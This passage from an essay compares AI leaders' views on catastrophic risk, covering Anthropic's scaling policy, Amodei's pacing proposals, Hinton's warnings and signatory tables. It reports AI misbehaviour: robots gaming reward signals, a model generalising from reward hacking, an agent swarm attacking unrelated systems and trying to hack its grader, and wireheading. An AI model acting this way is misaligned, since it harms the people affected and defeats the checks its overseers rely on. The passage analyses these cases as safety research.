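Here s is the present state of the office, s₀ is its state at the start, d measures the distance between them, and λ sets how heavily change counts against the robot. This also goes wrong, because d goes up when someone moves a chair, which gives the robot a reason to stop them. A better version compares the office with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

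Another idea is to penalize influence, so that the robot won't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. But the best-known measure of influence counts how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much those surroundings matter, so a button that cuts power to a million homes would count as a single bit.

Reward hacking sent the boat-racing program in circles. If developers reward the robot whenever it sees no mess, it could switch off its camera, cover the mess, or hide from people so that they can't tell it about new messes. The robot would score well while the office stayed dirty. The paper points out that a system may need to be quite sophisticated to do this dangerously, so the problem should get worse as AI improves.

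DeepMind's amplified oversight and OpenAI's Superalignment plan were both later attempts at the paper's third problem.

### Scaling up, and leaving OpenAI

At OpenAI, Amodei worked on safety and on making models bigger. He has said the two were connected, because people can't teach a model much by rating its answers until it can give answers worth rating. The scaling laws that he and his colleagues published in 2020 held over a very wide range of model sizes and amounts of computing. GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, then showed how much a bigger model could do.

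Every company with enough money could also learn from this work how to build more capable AI. Amodei has spent much of his career since then trying to manage a race that his research helped start.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, writes that Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it didn't take AI's downsides seriously enough. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to go and carry out your own with people you trust.

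Anthropic has described its existence as "a calculated bet". The company thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) made this argument with illustrative numbers. If things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic builds the technology first and a 60% chance when someone else does, then Anthropic would make the world less safe by quitting, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible.

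The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't change the other numbers. If another strong competitor makes every company hurry, both the 80% and the 60% could fall, and the world might have been better off with one fewer lab.

Amodei argues that Anthropic changes its rivals for the better through what he calls a "race to the top". In his November 2026 essay, he describes how this works in hiring. Many recruits join because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

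### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The best evidence for a race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. Anthropic borrowed the idea of safety levels from biology laboratories, which take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous capabilities as it trained them. If a model crossed a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone planning a catastrophic attack, Anthropic would have to add stronger safeguards, or pause if they weren't ready.

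The great advantage of this policy was that people didn't need to agree on when dangerous AI would arrive. Someone like Ng, who thought the thresholds were a long way off, should have expected it to be a very small burden. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, much as Amodei had hoped.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, though it hadn't shown this to be true.

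In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its commitment to stop training whenever adequate safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, told Time that it made little sense to bind Anthropic alone while competitors went ahead. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published reports about risk.

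Amodei gave a different reason for flexibility in a footnote to *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wrote that when a company commits to fixed safety requirements in advance, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are left out.

This is a good reason to keep revising the list, but a much weaker reason to drop the promise to stop, because that promise matters most when competitors are going ahead and stopping is expensive. Companies that copied Anthropic's strict policy can also copy the looser one, which would reverse the race to the top.

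### From a warning to Congress to a plan for the world

Amodei's public writing has moved from one fairly specific danger to proposals covering most of government. In July 2023 he testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and Russell. He said Anthropic had spent six months studying biological weapons with outside experts and found that AI could already supply, unreliably, some of the steps that are hard to find in textbooks or online. He warned that it might supply all of them within two to three years. He asked for tighter control of the chip supply chain, a system for testing and auditing models, and funding for research on measuring what they can do.

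Amodei's warning was new because it named a specific danger and a date, which also made it possible to check. The three years ended in July 2026. That June, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the hacking risks that had already appeared, so he seems to have expected them somewhat too early.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, is about the benefits of AI. Amodei imagined AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and ran as millions of copies, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He didn't expect it to do everything at once, because cells still take time to grow and clinical trials still need patients. The essay's new contribution was a detailed picture of success, which he thought people needed to have something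 to fight for.

Amodei returned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He asked readers to imagine that his country of geniuses had appeared and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. He listed five concerns: the AI's own aims, individuals who use it to cause destruction, people who use it to seize power, economic disruption, and unforeseeable side effects of very rapid change.

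He disagreed there both with people who were confident that AI will just do what it is trained to do and with people who were confident that it will inevitably seek power. He called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He thought training could go wrong in stranger ways, and gave an example that recalls the cleaning robot. In one experiment, Anthropic told a model not to hack its rewards but trained it on tasks where hacking worked. The model hacked them, seemed to conclude that it was bad, and began to behave badly in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling the model that hacking was allowed, because it could then hack without concluding that it was bad.

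In the June essay, Amodei asked for binding rules for the first time. Earlier, he had supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures, because in 2023 and 2024 he thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write anything stricter. He changed his mind mainly because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He thought the model's hacking ability showed beyond doubt that the danger was real.

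Like Russell, Amodei wanted AI models to be inspected before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with airplanes. If a model was trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, independent testers would check it for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed these tests, but could not block one for any other reason.

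Most of the essay is about other topics. Amodei wanted wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, and perhaps a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. He proposed a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. He also wanted democracies to share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, because he thinks a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from World War II.

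### A 25% chance of what?

In an October 2023 podcast interview with the investor Logan Bartlett, Amodei put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. His estimate combined the risks of AI misbehavior, misuse by people and governments, and conflict between them. In September 2025 he told an Axios conference that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither figure is an estimate of human extinction, so neither is directly comparable to Ng's 1 in 10 million.

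Amodei has been less forthcoming lately. In September 2026 the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Nate Soares in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That would be an odd description of 25%, since few people would board an airplane with that chance of crashing.

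In November Amodei wrote that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He objected to the common view that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He had made the same point at Anthropic's stock market debut that month, when he said there was a "gigantic difference" between paying little attention to safety and being obsessed with it (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

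He can believe this and still give a number. A forecast can be an average over the choices people might make:

P(disaster) = P(careful) · P(disaster, given careful) + P(careless) · P(disaster, given careless)

If the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and the chance of disaster is 5% if it is careful and 45% if it isn't, the overall forecast is 25%. People could still lower the risk to 5% by being careful.

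Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risk "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it, and the complaint is fair. If nobody knows how to align a system much smarter than people, a careful company could still fail. Anthropic also can't make other companies' choices for them, so from Amodei's position, some of the risk does look like chance.

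### Two reasons to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, three days after Jacob Coxon's viral resignation from Anthropic, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81*. Amodei wrote that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He had previously asked for tests and safeguards, but not for the industry to slow down.

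He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. He also thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

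His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, so that someone can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to catch cheating.

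Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter asking for one. Models then were too weak to deceive or scheme coherently, and he compared studying those behaviors in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

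This is hard to square with his earlier work. In 2016 he argued that researchers could make progress using systems far weaker than those of 2023, and a method he helped develop a year later for learning from human judgments proved him right. His best reply is that time is more useful when there is more to study, so if companies can slow down only once, they should do it late. But waiting for systems that are more useful to study also leaves less time if they turn out to be dangerous.

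### Five rules for Congress

The sequel, on November 30, turned the plan into an outline for a federal law. Its rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
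2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test every frontier model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of employees would check that safety practices work as the company describes them.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait longer.
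5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would have a way to slow the growth of capabilities until safety catches up.

The biggest change since June is that the rules would apply inside the company, including during the months of internal use that Hassabis's compulsory test would miss.

He considered two ways to carry out the fifth rule: limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or blocking the training or use of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he is more enthusiastic about blocking, because it rewards companies for making their technology safer.

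This proposal is very close to the original Responsible Scaling Policy, except that the government would enforce it on every company. No company would have to stop alone, which removes Kaplan's objection. Amodei's own objection that fixed requirements soon miss the biggest risks still applies, and a law is harder to revise than a company policy. He would presumably leave the details to an agency, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, points out that nobody can yet assess these risks well enough to avoid disputes over which models to block. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that would rather cap computing power.

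Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with the federal law to protect a company from lawsuits.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic has taken several steps on its own. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to allow time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this and that the delay would last longer if progress was too slow. The company has also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

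Anthropic is also moving staff from building models to safety and security. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff have already switched and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are following. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks the delay achieves less. The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress suggests that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working with their existing models during the delay.

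The forecasters expect more from the waiting periods, as long as companies use them after every advance:

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposed law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They noted that the delay from even a 60-day wait falls well short of the extra year or two Amodei said he wanted. Each day of the 60-day wait added a little over two days of delay. At that rate, a full year's delay would take a wait of nearly six months, and possibly more, because the 60-day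 wait added less delay per day than the 14-day wait.

Even if dangerous AI arrives on almost the same date, the six weeks were well spent if thieves would have stolen the new model's weights in December and can't in February. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the time is being used to improve security. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was using the gap for work it would have done anyway. The embedded evaluators should be able to find out, which is a good reason to have them.

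### Too self-interested, or too timid

Ng's charge that AI companies stoke fear to win publicity and helpful regulation applies to Amodei more than to almost anyone. Anthropic had just raised a record $81.3 billion from the public when he announced the delay, and its shares rose about 7% that morning. Investors evidently didn't think the delay would cost them much, though one morning's trading doesn't reveal Amodei's motives.

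Amodei thinks people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real, not because it has been marketed badly, and that he has a duty to be open about those risks. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. His proposals partly support him. They exempt small rivals, which a company trying to shut them out wouldn't do, and they would leave Anthropic open to lawsuits, which is not what a company would ask for if it were trying to escape responsibility. But a rule that slows every leading lab also helps whoever is ahead to stay there. Amodei says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

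Other critics think he is much too timid. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the "MisAnthropic Statement", which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The signers disagree about much else. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists Nobel and Turing Award winners among them, along with Beff Jezos, a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to go faster.

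Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver doing 90 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but he changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days. He wants the car to stop. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks a slowdown in one country can't be enough, because making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead.

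Amodei replies that a halt is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that sick people would wait longer for cures. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The promise to stop is the most important part of that reply, and it would reassure Amodei's critics more if he said what evidence would change his mind. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did this in advance by publishing thresholds. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a few weeks before the November essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company responded with a delay whose length it can set itself.

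## How their views compare with their teachers'

Hinton and his student Sutskever both fear superintelligence, while Jordan and his student Ng both think that kind of fear is mostly a distraction. But the students probably did not get their views on risk from their teachers, because the students usually went on record first.

### Hinton and Sutskever

Sutskever was talking about autonomous beings with their own goals by 2019. Hinton gave his public warning in May 2023, when he left Google. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, and no longer thought so. Soon afterward he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

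In 2023 Hinton mainly changed his forecast, though people usually call this a change of mind. Much of what he said wasn't new. In November 2015, The New Yorker quoted him as expecting human-level AI no sooner than 2070. Asked whether people could control it, he already made the comparison with mothers and babies that he is now known for. He said it was like a child controlling its parents, with an exception for babies, because mothers are biologically wired to respond to them. He also expected governments to use AI to terrorize people, but he carried on with his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

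Part of Hinton's reason was how much GPT-4 knew. He told MIT Technology Review that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has at most about one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suspected that backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight should change, might be a better learning method than the brain's. But GPT-4 had read vastly more than anyone could in a lifetime, and storing a lot of knowledge in few connections is different from learning quickly from few examples. Sutskever has complained that models are much worse than people at applying what they learn to new situations.

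The rest of his reason concerned copying. Hinton had spent his last years at Google looking for computers that would use as little power as a brain. In a machine like that, the weights work only in the hardware that learned them, so the knowledge dies with the machine. Digital models don't have this problem. If n identical copies each read different text, they can average the changes they would make to every weight:

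w ← w − η · (1/n) · Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂w, summed over the copies i = 1 to n

Here Lᵢ is the error of copy i on its own text. After each step, every copy has learned from what all the others read, so if a thousand copies each read one book, each copy has in effect read all thousand. People have to pass on what they know a sentence at a time. This is the best-supported part of Hinton's case, because companies already train models this way.

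It shows that AI could come to know far more than we do, but not that it would turn against us. To argue that it would, Hinton relies on the claim that a system will seek more control whatever its goal is, because control helps with almost any goal. Rogelberg (2025) reported Hinton's remedy in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*: giving AI the "maternal instincts" that Li objected to. Hinton admits he doesn't know how to build them in. He has also said that companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety, more than the 20% of its existing computing power that OpenAI promised Sutskever's team.

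Hinton's best-known estimate is a 10 to 20% chance that AI takes over, which he called a "wild guess" in a 2025 interview quoted by Fortune. That December he told CNN he had become more worried, because AI had advanced faster than he expected and was better at reasoning and at deceiving people, but Storyboard18 reports that he gave the same range. *Geoffrey Hinton warns Toast risk is 10-20% for humanity* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the estimate unscientific in October 2026.

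Huang has a point, since the number isn't based on data. Hinton said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50%, but that he gives a lower figure because other people he knows think the risk is smaller. His published range therefore partly reflects other people's opinions and shouldn't count as an independent expert estimate. That may be why the range hasn't changed as he has become more worried.

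Hinton's warnings have become more urgent. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, described the Hinton Lectures that November as a three-year warning about AI outsmarting human control. The same week, Hinton was preparing to warn European leaders about superintelligence. Sanganee (2026), in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, covered this for a Danish newspaper under a headline about AI killing us in three years. The headline's claim is much stronger than a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover, and humans could lose control of AI without everyone dying.

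Hinton has always worried about more than extinction. In October 2023, Fortune reported that his biggest worry at the time was the labor market (Fortune, 2023). By 2025 he was predicting that rich people would use AI to replace workers, which he blamed on "the capitalist system" rather than the technology (Fortune, 2026). Hinton's student Sutskever says much less about jobs, so Hinton is closer to Li on this subject.

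At a press conference in October 2024, on the day he won the Nobel Prize in physics, Hinton said he was particularly proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman. He said Altman had turned out to care much less about safety than about profits. The student was Sutskever, who had by then said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. The memo Sutskever later testified about was mainly about Altman's honesty, so Hinton's remark is better evidence of his own opinion of Altman than of Sutskever's motives.

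Hinton and his former student Sutskever disagree most about how to respond to AI risk. Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, while Sutskever runs a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. Sutskever also expected scaling to work before Hinton did, which gave him reason to worry earlier. Hinton said in 2024 that Sutskever used to insist that bigger models would simply work better. Hinton had thought this was a bit of a cop-out and that the field would also need new ideas, but he conceded that Sutskever had basically been right.

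### Jordan and Ng

Jordan, Ng's doctoral adviser, set out his view in an April 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. It starts with an ultrasound his pregnant wife had 14 years earlier. A geneticist pointed to white spots around the baby's heart and said they raised the chance of Down syndrome to 1 in 20. A further test could settle the question, but it had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine. He suspected that the newer machine was showing harmless specks that the older one would have missed. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter. Jordan reckoned that many other parents were getting the same bad advice every day, and that some babies were dying as a result.

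No intelligent machine did this. Jordan argues that we are building huge systems out of data, statistics and decisions, but have no branch of engineering that can make them safe in the way civil engineering made bridges safe. He thought researchers were very far from imitating human intelligence, and that both the excitement and the fear about doing so got too much attention. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), he argued that much of our intelligence is social and cultural, so a single humanlike mind is a poor goal. He would rather combine computing with economics and statistics to design systems that work well for large numbers of people.

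Ng agrees with Jordan that human-level AI is a long way off and that fear of it distracts people from engineering. But he calls AI "the new electricity", the kind of enthusiasm Jordan distrusts. Jordan's essay also raises a problem for Ng's plan to regulate applications. The new ultrasound machine was better than the old one, and the British study may have been sound. The harm came from using them together, and a regulator who inspected each separately could have approved both.

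Ng told his Mars joke three years before Jordan's essay, so he wasn't repeating the essay. Russell was a very different influence on him at Berkeley. In 2000 the two published a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from someone's behavior what reward that person is pursuing. Russell later made a related idea the center of his plan for controllable AI, in which machines stay uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Ng went on to use such methods to teach model helicopters to fly stunts. He knew early on that the right reward is hard to write down, but he treated this as an ordinary engineering problem.

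### Hutter and Legg

Legg and Hutter share a definition of intelligence that leaves out whether an agent's goals are good. In 2011 Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. Hutter's tone is more detached. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he separated AI that thinks faster from AI that thinks better. If a simulated society and its surroundings all ran twice as fast, its members would notice no difference, though outside observers would. He also considered whether individual lives would seem less valuable once anyone could copy a mind cheaply, but he gave no probability of disaster.

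Hutter has done technical work on the danger, though. In 2016 he and his student Tom Everitt published *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. An agent is wireheading when it takes control of its own reward signal. Legg and Hutter had noticed this weakness in their perfect agent. An ordinary learning agent picks the action that it expects to bring the most reward. Everitt and Hutter's agent treats reward only as evidence about what people value, and tries to achieve what they value.

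If the hospital rewards an ordinary AI agent for a shorter waiting list, the agent gains by deleting patients from it. The new agent should recognize that a list it has tampered with is no longer evidence of whether patients are getting treatment. But it could still choose actions that produce flattering evidence, so the researchers also restricted it to actions that it expects not to distort the evidence. Under their assumptions, it then has no reason to tamper. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, since a real system would have to know which actions distort the evidence.

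Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, was another of Hutter's doctoral students. Legg, Leike and Everitt all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Hutter may have shaped their views, but they could easily have chosen him because of views they already held. He was one of very few academics with a mathematical theory of general intelligence, so people who already took AGI seriously had a good reason to study with him. Legg, for example, had worked at Webmind, a startup trying to build a thinking machine, before he went to Lugano.

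### Advisers who said little about risk

Perona, Li's main adviser, has no well-known public position on catastrophic risk. Koch, her other adviser, wrote in a 2017 newspaper article that people would have to enhance their brains with technology to keep up with AI, and in March 2023 he signed a letter asking for a pause. Tubali writes in *The inner life we're trading away* that Koch also thinks reflective self-consciousness separates people from intelligent machines. In 2015 Ng used the difference between intelligence and sentience to play down the danger. Koch makes a similar distinction but still wanted a pause, which is reasonable because a machine can do harm without feeling anything.

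Maguire, who supervised Hassabis's doctorate, studied memory and navigation. She died in January 2025 and left no known public statement on AI risk. Amodei's adviser, Berry, studies the retina and hasn't been prominent in the debate either.

### An employer and a junior colleague

Ng gave Amodei his first job in AI, but by mid-2016, less than a year after Amodei left Baidu, they disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on AI safety yet. Both had seen the same progress in speech recognition, but while Ng saw AI becoming more useful, Amodei came to think it might become dangerous sooner than people expected.

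Amodei's friends may have influenced his views on AI risk more than his boss did. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded early research on AI risk, disclosed in 2017 that Amodei was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its director, Holden Karnofsky. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led the work on learning from human judgments, lived there too. Nine years later, Christiano was the main speaker at the Hinton Lectures.

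Hinton now approves of Amodei's warnings. Kennedy (2026) reports that Hinton is pleased Anthropic talks openly about the dangers of its own technology (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

### Who signed what

Hinton's fellow pioneers Bengio and LeCun disagree about as much as Ng and Amodei do. Bengio fears that AI systems with goals of their own could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. In 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. LeCun thinks that language models understand too little of the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, and that intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate anyone. He expects engineers to build safe objectives and guardrails into future systems, much as they made jet engines reliable.

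Three public statements allow a rough comparison, but they ask for very different things:

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly.
- **May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't ask anyone to stop anything.
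- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

| Person | Pause, March 2023 | Extinction risk, May 2023 | Superintelligence ban, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Didn't sign | Signed | Signed |
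| His student Ilya Sutskever | Not found | Signed | Hadn't signed by October 2025 |
| Michael Jordan | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| His student Andrew Ng | Opposed it publicly | Disagreed publicly | Not found |
| Marcus Hutter | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| His student Shane Legg | Not found | Signed | Not found |
| Pietro Perona | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Christof Koch | Signed | Not found | Not found |
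| Their student Fei-Fei Li | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Eleanor Maguire | Not found | Not found | Died before it |
| Her student Demis Hassabis | Not found | Signed | Hadn't signed by October 2025 |
| Michael Berry | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| His student Dario Amodei | Not found | Signed | Hadn't signed by October 2025 |
| Mustafa Suleyman (no doctoral adviser) | Not found | Signed | Hadn't signed by October 2025 |
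| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Opposed it publicly | Didn't sign | Not found |

"Not found" is weak evidence that someone didn't sign. For the pause letter, it means only that the name isn't among the first 505 of 31,810 signatures, as reposted in Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023). For the extinction statement, it means the name isn't among the hundreds displayed on the Center for AI Safety's page, which has a button to show more. For the proposed ban, it means the Future of Life Institute didn't name the person among its prominent signers. Surnames can also mislead, since the Hutter on the first two lists is Frank Hutter, a professor in Freiburg.

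The lab leaders' entries in the last column come from *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, which found that no leader of an AI company had signed by October 2025. That is slightly too broad, since the Future of Life Institute lists two AI company executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, among the signers, but neither runs one of the labs in this comparison.

Even when someone is confirmed not to have signed a statement, they may not disagree with it. Hinton told The New York Times that he hadn't signed the pause letter because he didn't want to publicly criticize Google or other companies while he still worked at Google. Li's name isn't on the extinction statement, but Cuéllar, who led the California report with her, signed it, and that report took catastrophic risk seriously. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* confirmed that LeCun didn't sign the statement,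 but his absence is easier to interpret because he has often explained why he disagrees. He and Ng also held an online discussion in April 2023 to argue against the pause. Ng thought governments shouldn't halt a technology they didn't understand.

Five of the seven second-generation leaders signed the extinction statement, but none of the five appears as a signer of the call for a pause or the call for a ban. All five were building advanced AI by then. They could call preventing extinction a priority without changing their plans, while a pause or a ban would have stopped some of their work.

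### Does the teacher predict the student?

If we divide people crudely into those who take extinction from AI seriously and those who don't, Sutskever falls on the same side as his adviser, Hinton, and Ng falls on the same side as his, Jordan. Legg's view roughly matches that of his adviser, Hutter, if Hutter's research on safety counts as taking the risk seriously. The other advisers are left out because they said too little or because the comparison is too unclear.

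Three matches out of three sounds impressive, but if each pair had an even chance of matching, all three would match one time in eight. Chance matches become more likely when most people in the group hold the same view. If three quarters of the teachers and three quarters of the students were worried, and teachers had no influence at all, a given pair would match with probability

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

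and all three would match about 24% of the time.

The pattern also disappears when we include these teachers' postdocs. LeCun did a postdoc with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, and Bengio did one with Jordan at MIT a few years later. Hinton therefore trained both Sutskever and LeCun, and Jordan trained both Ng and Bengio. The two added pairs are both mismatches, which makes the count three matches and two mismatches, about what coin tosses would give. Postdocs are usually shorter than doctorates, so they may be a weaker test, but in both mismatches the teacher and student hold nearly opposite views.

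These leaders' views track their early contact with arguments about AI safety more closely than they track their teachers' views. Legg was writing about the danger in 2008, and he, Hassabis and Suleyman founded DeepMind together two years later. Sutskever and Amodei were both discussing it by 2016. All five signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. But early contact may not be the cause, since people often seek out arguments they already find plausible. Hearing the arguments also doesn't always persuade people. Ng has heard them since at least 2015, and in 2023 he asked worried researchers to explain their concerns and remained unconvinced. Bengio knew the arguments for years before he took them to heart.

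The fields these leaders studied explain very little about their views on AI risk. Li and Amodei both studied physics but disagree about which dangers matter most, and Ng and Sutskever are both computer scientists but disagree about nearly everything to do with risk.

Direct work with the largest models looks like a more promising explanation, because the five signers all led labs that built them or hoped to, while Ng left Baidu in 2017 and Li returned to Stanford in 2018. LeCun is a clear exception, since he spent a decade as a leading AI scientist at Meta, which trains large language models. Bengio is the opposite exception, because he became very worried while working at a university. Legg and Sutskever also had their fears before the large models existed, so working on the models can't have caused them. Those fears may have been part of what drew them to the work.

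Hinton's change of mind between 2015 and 2023 is more informative than any of the pairs, because his training stayed the same and he already had the main argument for why a less intelligent being can't easily control a more intelligent one. After he saw what large language models could do, he cut his forecast by decades and began warning the public. This suggests that expecting powerful AI soon affects researchers' views of the risk more than who taught them. But a shorter forecast can't be the whole explanation, because Ng has also cut his, from centuries to decades, and he still calls the warnings science fiction.

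## How near human-level AI is, and whether safety work can wait

Ng thinks AGI is still decades away, while Hassabis expects it within two to three years. Their forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently, so the table lists each forecast with its date and the system it predicts.

| Person | Date | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | 2015 | AI that might "turn evil" | Perhaps hundreds of years, perhaps thousands |
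| Ng | February and August 2026 | AI that can do any intellectual task a person can | Decades |
| Legg | December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely 2025; average 2028; 90% range 2018 to 2036 |
| Legg | Late 2025 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade |
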